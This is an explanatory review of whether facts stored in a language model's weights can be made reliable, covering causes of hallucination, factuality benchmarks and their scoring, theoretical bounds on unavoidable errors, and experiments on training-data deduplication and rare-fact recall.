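# Can the facts stored in a language model's weights be made reliable? The evidence on reducing factual errors

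## What parametric knowledge is and how its reliability is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Parametric knowledge is the facts a model can state from those weights alone, without a search engine, a supplied document or any other tool. A closed-book question is a factual question the model must answer this way. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination, or confabulation.

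Such recall matters even for models that can search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model has to recognise the acronyms and context in a request before it can search for the right thing. A model may come to hold more facts, more dependably recall the facts it holds, or decline to answer (abstain) when it lacks the fact. These three kinds of improvement are easy to confuse.

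### How facts get into the weights

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a very large collection of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels any sentence as a fact, but after enough passages about the capital of France, "Paris" becomes the most likely continuation of "The capital of France is". *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes all of a model's knowledge as statistical associations between tokens.

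Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, compare storing facts in weights to lossy compression, which always loses some of the original. They count a model as knowing that Paris is the capital of France only if it can use the fact in other sentences, rather than just reproduce memorised wording. To study how this knowledge forms, they trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer, and tested each person's attributes in sentence patterns that the training text had not used for that person. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Their progress then stalled, for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before they began to link the right attributes to the right names. At the same point they began to give overconfident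 answers about people who were not in the training data, which shows that error-free text can still lead to false answers. The models had only 44 million parameters and the biographies were very uniform, so the timings are weak evidence about commercial models.

A model can also forget a fact it learned earlier in training. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining in intervals of 20,000 steps. It reports that models forgot about 5% of the facts that an interval's text stated more than a thousand times, while learning about 8% of the facts that it stated one to ten times.

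After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards. This post-training shapes how the model answers and when it declines, but it seems to add few facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that models acquire new facts slowly this way and that doing so can cause hallucinations. It adds that post-training may mainly teach a model to extract what it already stored during pretraining.

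*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes facts and language patterns in a standard model as distributed across the same billions of parameters, which makes a single fact hard to inspect or update. The paper's experimental alternative queries a separate database as it writes. The database holds 54.6 million entries of the form "entity, relation, value", which anyone can edit.

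Some newer designs include lookup tables inside the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a module that uses the last few tokens to pick out rows in large tables, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes such layers in a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The rows hold lists of numbers rather than the readable statements found in a reference work.

### Four causes of a false answer

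The model may never have learned the fact. Suppose that James Frida Zhu, an invented person in Zucchet and colleagues' biographies, was born in Shanghai, but the training text never mentions Zhu. Then no phrasing of the question will retrieve the birthplace from the weights. The remedy is wider training data or a larger model, and the model should abstain when asked about facts it still lacks.

A second possibility is that the model learned something false or out of date. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists misconceptions in the training text, sources that contradict each other and facts that have since changed. For example, two well-known reference websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, and a model can learn the wrong one. These errors call for cleaning the training data or correcting the fact in the weights. Training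 the model to abstain when unsure should help much less, because the model may state a well-learned falsehood as firmly and consistently as a truth.

A model may also fail to recall a fact that is stored in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet cannot answer which famous band first played there. They call a fact encoded if the model can complete it in a context like the one it learned from, and recalled if the model can produce it in answer to other questions. A recall failure calls for better post-training, or for letting the model generate text to work towards an answer (thinking), rather than for more data.

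Finally, the model may guess when it should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute this guessing to grading that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. The remedy is to penalize wrong answers in both training and tests.

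These causes overlap. A missing fact leads to a false statement only if the model also guesses, so the birthday error may be both a gap in knowledge and a failure to abstain. More training data would fix the error by supplying the date. Abstaining would also prevent it, but the user would be left without an answer.

It is hard to tell from a model's answers which cause is at work. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose rephrasing the question, about ten times by default, without adding hints. If any version brings out the right answer, they count the knowledge as accessible. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation, a narrower use of the word than usual. The test is generous because one right answer is enough, and some right answers could be lucky guesses. Among errors classed as accessible, one model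 answered the typical question correctly in only 17% of rephrasings, and another in 13%. Calderon and colleagues are much stricter. They count a fact as known only if the model is right more than half the time on each of four differently worded questions, two of them in the reverse direction.

Published work often ignores such distinctions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had done so.

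Errors in summarising a supplied document differ from all four. If a company report gives sales growth of 4% and the summary gives 14%, the model had the right figure in its input and did not need to draw on its parametric knowledge. Researchers call this a failure of faithfulness, as opposed to factuality. A faithful summary can also be factually wrong, because it repeats any false claims in the document.

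### The measures

Each response on a closed-book test is right, wrong or an abstention, and some tests add a category for partly right answers. Five quantities can be calculated from the number of responses in each category and the model's confidence.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The error rate among answers given is the share of attempted questions that it gets wrong, which is how often someone who reads only the answers will see an error. In the AA-Omniscience benchmark, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with abstentions counting as zero. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) defines a perfectly calibrated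 model as one that is right on 75% of the answers to which it attaches 75% confidence.

The table compares two imaginary models on the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 500 right and 50 wrong and abstains on 450. Model B gets 650 right and 300 wrong and abstains on 50. Calibration also depends on confidence, so the example assumes that both models attach 90% confidence to every answer they give. The table also includes the F-score, another common measure, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

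| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 500/1,000 = 50% | 650/1,000 = 65% | B |
| Error rate among answers given | 50/550 = 9% | 300/950 = 32% | A |
| Hallucination rate | 50/500 = 10% | 300/350 = 86% | A |
| Net score | 50 − 5 = 45 | 65 − 30 = 35 | A |
| F-score | 64.5% | 66.7% | B |
| Calibration at 90% stated confidence | right on 91% | right on 68% | A |

B answered 400 more questions than A, getting 150 more right and 250 more wrong. Whether that makes B better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score deducts one point, the same as the reward for a right answer. With a penalty of half a point, B would win by 50 to 47.5, and at 0.6 the two would tie. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, also consider a penalty of nine points, at which a model scores above zero only if more than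 90% of its attempted answers are right. A scores just above zero, with an average of 0.05 points per question, and B averages −2.05.

Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on one test. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. Accuracy is slightly higher for o4-mini, but its net score is −51, compared with −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

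Each of these measures can mislead by itself. A model that never abstains and gets 990 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because the measure excludes correct answers. A model that always abstains has a net score of zero, which Jackson and colleagues concede would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their first results. The F-score can reward guessing, because answering one more question raises it, on average, whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score. A model scoring 60% therefore gains, on average, from a guess that is 35% likely to be right.

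Calibration has to be measured separately, and Wei and colleagues did so in two ways. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and they asked the same question 100 times to see whether the most frequent answer was correct about as often as it appeared. Models from 2024 consistently overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage.

### The closed-book tests

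OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024, with 4,326 short questions such as which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). Hired trainers wrote the questions, each of which had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*, for example, had to name the season. Trainers could continue with a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A second trainer answered every question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third trainer then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and 2.8% had real faults, such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources, so Wei and colleagues estimated the test's own error rate at about 3%.

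*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Google, fixed further problems and cut the set to 1,000 questions. The researchers allowed only one question per source document and removed near-duplicates; the original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers, rebalanced the topics and answer types, and corrected or removed questions with wrong labels or irreconcilable sources.

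They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. The listed answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578, and a response of 2,111,532 had counted as wrong under the old grading instructions. Some errors remained after the corrections. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, but the listed answer is the city's longitude, 33.7738.

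Scores on SimpleQA Verified reflect parametric knowledge only while tools are off. With tools, Haas and colleagues report, models become nearly perfect.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often models decline to answer. The *SimpleQA Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% when given only the question. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has added a line telling models that a wrong guess carries no penalty. Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Its scores now mainly measure what models can answer when pushed to guess, and very little about whether they decline when they don't know.

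For AA-Omniscience, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gives models the opposite instruction, that saying they do not know is better than giving a wrong answer. At its launch in November 2025, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative publications, revised or discarded ambiguous ones, and tested them on models from several companies to filter for difficulty. Automation makes the test easy to extend, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour models related to GPT-5, and all the questions are in English.

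Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, repaired others and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### Hard questions and ordinary use

All three tests select for difficult questions, so their error rates can't be read as the rate a user would encounter. Suppose a new model errs on 200 of 10,000 everyday questions, or 2%. A test-builder keeps only the 500 questions that some older model failed, and these include 180 of the new model's errors. The new model's error rate on the test is then 36%. A reader can't work back from 36% to 2% without knowing how many easy questions the builder discarded and how the model does on them.

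A model's score depends partly on how many easy questions the test includes. In the last filtering step for SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly. This lowered the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the best model on the test, from 58.4% to 55.6%, though the model had not changed. Most models also score lower on AA-Omniscience 1.1 than on the original, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the removal of easy questions (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). Such tests remain useful for comparing models on the same questions under the same instructions.

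Measured error rates are lower on everyday requests. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts the share of incorrect claims at 12.9% for GPT-4o, which answered 60.8% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly. Question difficulty explains only part of the difference, because the model could search the web in the production test but not on SimpleQA. Measuring a closed-book error rate for ordinary use would require testing the model without tools on a representative sample of what people ask.

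### How reliable is reliable enough

An error rate that is tolerable in a short answer can be too high in a long one. If an answer contains 50 independent facts and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. With 24 facts, the chance is about 79%. Both counts are realistic, since small models in Zhao and colleagues' tests averaged between 24 and 51 checkable facts per short biography.

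Real errors are often not independent, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will get many details wrong together. At the same error rate per fact, this clustering leaves more answers entirely correct, so the share of 50-fact answers with no errors is somewhere between 61% and 99%.

How reliable a model needs to be depends on its use. Someone settling an argument about a band can tolerate one error in a hundred, but a clerk who copies 50 facts into a record and wants the whole record to be right 95% of the time needs each fact to be about 99.9% reliable. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need the model to answer roughly 3,000 representative questions in a row without an error. The tester would also need a far more accurate answer key than SimpleQA's, on which even a flawless model would appear to get about 30 questions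 in every thousand wrong.

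## Mathematical arguments that some errors are unavoidable

Many writers have argued that language models will always hallucinate, and some have offered statistical or computability proofs. The statistical proofs calculate how often a model will be wrong about facts that its training text never stated. The computability proofs show that no program can answer every possible question correctly, regardless of how it is trained. None of these proofs rules out a model that never states a falsehood, because a model can abstain, but the statistical proofs do show that there is a limit to how much a model can know.

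### The 2023 theorem

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied a model trained under ideal conditions, in which the training text contains no falsehoods, each document states at most one fact, and the world does not change. They expect real models, which train on messier text, to err at least as often.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. They found no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, where a model can learn a rule that covers every similar comparison.

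They proved that, with at least 99% probability, the share of a model's statements that are false satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The singleton rate is the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The last two terms are usually tiny, because plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths and training sets are very large. The proof also assumes that, once the training text is fixed, every unseen statement is as likely as any other to be true. If some people eat the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors than the bound suggests.

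Calibration here means that the model generates statements about as often as they appear in real text. Suppose half of all future posts about lunch will describe meals that are not in the training text. A model that predicts text well will then give about half its probability to unseen meals. Nearly all possible unseen meals never took place, and the training text doesn't show which ones did, so about half of the model's statements about lunch will be false.

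The theorem gives much less reason to expect invented academic references, which were among the best-known hallucinations at the time. Most articles are listed several times in training text, on their authors' web pages and in publication indexes, so few are singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors have other causes, such as a model too small to store every title.

### From writing statements to judging them

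The 2023 theorem did not cover questions or the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in their 2025 paper. They used a reduction, a proof that one task is at least as hard as another, to show that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid.

The judging task is a hypothetical test of classifying statements as valid or as errors. Half the statements are valid, drawn according to their frequency in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from all E plausible errors. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. Statements with a probability above 1/E are classified as valid, and the rest as errors.

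A wrong verdict on the test implies errors in the model's own output. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/E. The statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate of the model's output as to its failure rate on the test.

Now suppose the model rejects some true statements, and that these make up 20% of the training text. They are then 10% of the test. A calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on statements below the threshold, because that is how much of the text lies there. The true statements can take up only a little of it, since each gets at most 1/E. The rest has to go to false statements. Adding the two cases gives

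error rate ≥ 2 × failure rate on the test − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: it is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

This result does not depend on the model's architecture or on its writing one word at a time. It also covers errors not caused by missing facts. Older models that used only the previous two words could not reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to end "She lost it and was completely out of". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", such a model must be wrong at least half the time. A better model can fix that error, but it does not help with a birthday that did not appear in the training data.

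### Why unseen birthdays cannot be learned

Kalai and colleagues model arbitrary facts as questions whose correct answers are each drawn at random from a fixed set, independently of the other answers. Learning that one person was born on 4 March, for example, doesn't help predict anyone else's birthday.

If the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, training would have produced the same model whatever the date was. The proof can therefore treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. No method of judging that person's birthday can then beat a coin toss on the balanced test, because a model that accepts more dates is more likely to accept the true one but accepts false ones at the same rate. If questions about unseen birthdays make up 20% of all questions, they add about 10 percentage points to the expected failure rate on the test, which the factor of two in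 the reduction converts to an error rate of about 20%.

The unseen share can't be counted directly, so Kalai and colleagues estimate it with the Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The method uses the share of observations that occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. This works because, if one birthday statement is removed at random from the training text, the remaining text lacks it only if it was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore how often a statement would have been new to someone who had read all the others, and the next statement is in nearly the same position.

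The estimate is very accurate for large samples. Under a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues quote, the singleton rate of 100 million statements has a 99% chance of being within 0.06 percentage points of the true unseen share. For 10,000 statements, the margin is about 6 points.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose 100 training statements give birthdays, 80 of them Einstein's and the other 20 each a different person's. The singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The error rate in the theorem is weighted the same way, so it assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Users will see more errors than this rate if they ask mainly about obscure people, and fewer if they ask mainly about Einstein.

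### The bound worked for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues proved that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so this term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. Their own example has a singleton rate of 20%. The table shows what the bound then gives for different amounts of training data.

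| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none (the formula gives −71%) |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative, and it rises above zero only at about 330,000. This is a weakness of the proof, which allows a wide margin for chance in small samples, and does not mean that a model trained on less text would make fewer errors.

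For large N the bound is nearly exact. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for anyone else. With 100 million examples and a 20% singleton rate, this model errs at most 20.1% of the time, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach is between 18.0% and 20.1%.

The theorem assumes that the text contains no errors and that each fact is written in only one way. These simplifications make the bound cautious, and Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations where either assumption fails. The theorem also assumes that facts are purely random, which can make the bound too high. Few real facts are as patternless as birthdays. A surname, for instance, is a clue to a birthplace, so a model can make fewer errors about birthplaces than the bound implies, even for people it has never read about. The bound's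 terms are also a poor basis for predicting exact hallucination rates. In experiments that varied the singleton rate, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the weight of each term changed considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

### How abstaining escapes the bound

The bound is informative only when δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, so an easy improvement would remain for training to make. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so, which fits this explanation.

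A finished assistant need not keep δ small. A model could memorise every birthday in its training text and say "I don't know" about everyone else, so that it never states a false birthday. If 20% of the questions are about unseen people, the training distribution gives dates for those questions and the model does not. δ is then 20 percentage points, which cancels the singleton rate, so the bound allows an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues give a simpler example of a program that has a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything they can't answer. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Kalai and Vempala had also warned in 2023 against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

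In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". The word "calibrated" has two meanings. The birthday model that abstains is miscalibrated only as an imitation of its training text. It is perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense, because it answers only when certain and is then always right.

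Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to eliminate factual errors. A calibrated base model learns how often writers decline to answer a question, but the facts those writers lack differ from the facts the model lacks. A biographer who knows a person's birthday states it, and a model that was not trained on that biography will imitate the confident style of biographies without having learned the date.

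Suppose a model is asked for 1,000 birthdays, 800 of which appear in its training text. If it guesses the other 200, it will get about 0.5 right on average and 199.5 wrong. If it abstains on those 200, it loses that half a right answer but avoids all the wrong ones. No model trained on this text can expect to get more than about 800.5 right, however it is built or post-trained, because the text doesn't contain the other dates. Only more facts, from further training or a search tool, can raise that figure. The theorem therefore limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, but it doesn't force the model to make any false statements. Grading that counts only right answers would still score the guessing model about half a point higher.

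Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept the 2023 framework but dropped the requirement that the model be calibrated. Even then, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never stating anything new. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Suppose there are U unseen statements, all equally likely to be true, and at most K true statements in total. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/U chance of being true. A model that innovates therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U, and on average at least that fraction of its new statements will be false.

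Das and Srivastava's bounds do not depend on the size of the training set. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakened as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucination even in a model that still made unsupported statements. Das and Srivastava do assume that the model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true. That assumption does not hold for a model that has learned to add, which can correctly state a sum it never read. They also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while leaving it able to say new things.

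*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies models that learn to produce valid strings of a language from examples. It shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

### The computability argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that any language model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a ground truth, a function that gives the correct output for every input. They infer their conclusion from a proof that language models cannot learn all computable functions.

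The underlying technique is diagonalisation. Every language model is a finite program, so all possible models can in principle be put in a numbered list, and so can all possible questions. Suppose the correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than what model 1 answers, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 answers, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. Retraining a model does not help, because the retrained version is also on the list. A small change to the definition makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. If the correct answer to question 10 must differ from the answers of all the first ten models, and the same rule applies to every other question, then model 10 is wrong on question 10 and on every later question.

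The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on factual recall. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that the proof assumes someone can define a ground truth outside the list of models. The proof defines this ground truth specifically to make each model wrong, but real facts, such as people's birthdays, are not chosen that way. The proof also has to count "I don't know" as an error, because otherwise a model that always abstained would be a counterexample. Finally, it doesn't show how often anyone would ask the questions that a given model gets wrong.

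*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) addresses this last point. It first proves a stronger theorem than Xu and colleagues did, that there is a single ground truth on which every language model, whatever its design or training data, fails on infinitely many inputs. It then argues that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can still be negligible, because infinitely many failures can be rare in practice. Suppose the first question a model gets wrong makes up 1 in 2 million user requests, the second 1 in 4 million, the third 1 in 8 million, and so on without end. The total failure rate is only 1 in a million.

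This reply is compatible with the singleton bound, which applies to a training set of a given size. As more text arrives from the same source, the unseen share shrinks towards zero and the minimum error rate shrinks with it, though perhaps very slowly. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most-mentioned fact is proportional to 1/i^1.25, a distribution with many rare facts. The unseen share then falls roughly in proportion to N^−0.2, so cutting it from 20% to 2% would take 100,000 times as much text. New people and events also keep adding facts that no existing text contains. For arbitrary facts, then, the text needed may be far more than anyone could collect, and abstaining is the more practical way to make false statements rare.

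### The trade-off between coverage and error

A model that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, so we also need to know how many questions a model can answer without error. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, answers this for an extreme case. The usual axioms of arithmetic prove some statements, refute others and leave the rest open. Imamura considers a program that always responds, either with an answer or by abstaining. It says "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every statement they refute, and it may abstain on the open ones.

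No such program can exist. The statements to which it answered "yes" would form a set containing everything provable and nothing refutable, and a computer could always tell whether a statement belonged to it. Logicians proved decades ago that there is no such set. A program that is never wrong about what the axioms settle must therefore abstain on some of the statements they settle. Imamura notes that the obstacle disappears in this case if the program is not required to respond. It could search through all possible proofs and stop when it found a proof or a refutation, but on a statement the axioms leave open it would run forever, and the user would never know whether to keep waiting.

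Imamura describes this as a worst-case result that does not estimate how often real models hallucinate. The result does not apply to every part of mathematics, since a program can in principle correctly settle every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. It also does not limit how accurately a program can answer questions about birthdays or any other finite list of facts, because the program can store the list as a lookup table.

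For ordinary factual questions, the trade-off is statistical. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes it in terms of coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. It recommends plotting risk at every level of coverage and comparing models by the area under the curve, where smaller is better. Otherwise, a model could halve its number of wrong answers and seem to improve by withholding half its answers at random, without getting any better at deciding when to abstain.

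The thousand birthday questions show how far apart two such curves can be. Suppose two models have learned the same 800 answers and would guess the other 200. The first can identify exactly which birthdays it has learned, so it can answer 80% of the questions with no errors, and its risk rises to 11% at 90% coverage and 20% at full coverage. The second cannot distinguish what it has learned from its guesses and abstains at random, so its risk is about 20% at every level of coverage. The areas under the curves are about 0.02 and 0.20. The proofs allow both models, and only experiments can show which one real language models resemble more.

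## Training experiments on repetition and deduplication

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts the text lacks altogether, so it matters how often the text repeats itself. Most developers deduplicate their data, removing repeated text before pretraining, and experiments show that this makes models copy less of their training text. Other experiments show that models must be trained on a fact many times before they can recall it, so deduplication could also harm recall.

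### How deduplication works

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used two methods to remove duplicates. One deletes the extra copies of any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs word for word in more than one document. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the method joins the whole dataset into one sequence and alphabetically sorts its suffixes, which are the stretches of text running from each point to the end. For "banana", the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do here, so a single pass through the sorted list finds the repeated passages.

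The other method, MinHash, finds documents that are nearly the same. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The overlap between two documents is the number of sequences found in both, divided by the number found in either. To estimate this quickly, a hash function gives every sequence an effectively random number, and the method records only the lowest number in each document. The chance that two documents share the same lowest number equals their overlap. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group matched. For an overlap of s, the probability of a match is

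1 − (1 − s^8)^14

which is about 5% when s is 50%, 77% when s is 75% and over 99.9% when s is 90%. The method then keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates.

Near-duplicates don't always state the same facts. Lee and colleagues found that many were computer-generated pages, identical except for names, places or dates. If two 200-word match reports differ only in the score, they share 191 of 201 distinct five-word sequences (95%), so MinHash will almost certainly delete one. The deleted report's score may appear nowhere else in the data. A paraphrase shares few five-word sequences with the original, so MinHash keeps it even though it repeats the same facts.

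### Effects on copying and prediction

Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence of wedding advice 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web dataset. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4, one on C4 with near-duplicates removed, and one on C4 with exact repeated passages removed. Each model then wrote 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the tokens written by the model trained on the original C4 belonged to a 50-token stretch copied from the training data, compared with 0.19% after near-duplicate removal and 0.14% after exact-passage removal.

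They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The models performed about equally well on web text that had no duplicates in the training set. The models trained on deduplicated data did worse on text that the original model had seen many times, but better on Wikipedia, even though their training sets were smaller.

Neither result is about factual accuracy. A model that recites repeated training text less often may be just as likely to give a wrong birthday. Lee and colleagues state that they did not investigate the negative consequences of deduplication, and they name closed-book question answering as a task that requires memorisation. They also warn that deleting repeated passages could remove attributions, so that a model learns a claim without learning who made it.

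### How far to deduplicate

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) later compared deduplication methods by the overall quality of the resulting models. It reports that, for models with a billion parameters, exact-passage removal did better than MinHash alone, and adding MinHash to it brought no further improvement.

Penedo and colleagues found that more deduplication doesn't always help, though they had expected it to. They started with 96 snapshots of the web, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Removing duplicates across all the snapshots left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on these scored little better than models trained on data with no deduplication. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on these scored clearly better.

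To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a snapshot from 2013 and compared the 10% of text that had survived deduplication across all snapshots with the 90% that had not. A model trained on the surviving text did worse. When they inspected that text, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A page that stays on the web for years appears in many snapshots, so deduplicating across all of them removes nearly all its copies while leaving junk that appeared only once. They suspect that the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning out clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

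The benefit of deduplication also varies by language. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the work beyond English, found improvements in most of the languages tested but little or none in some. Even those languages improved with "rehydration", which uses duplicate counts to decide which documents to repeat in the final dataset. The number of copies of a page is therefore useful information that deduplication alone discards.

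*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing whole near-duplicate documents lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 51.89 to 51.51. Removing repeated passages within documents raised it to about 52.9, whether or not whole-document deduplication came first. Using both steps gave the highest score on TriviaQA, the trivia benchmark among the eight. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing how deduplication affects factual recall, but the differences are small and the scores do not separate wrong answers from abstentions.

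Large amounts of verbatim repetition can still harm a model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which repeating a small fraction of the data made models worse at predicting new text, though the damage did not rise steadily with the amount of repetition. It also notes that near-duplicates and paraphrased templates remain even in aggressively deduplicated datasets.

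### Why rare facts are hard to learn

Models answer questions about often-mentioned facts far more accurately than questions about rarely mentioned ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000.

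The counts are rough, because when the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. Human annotators who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is some evidence that rare facts aren't harder for reasons other than their rarity.

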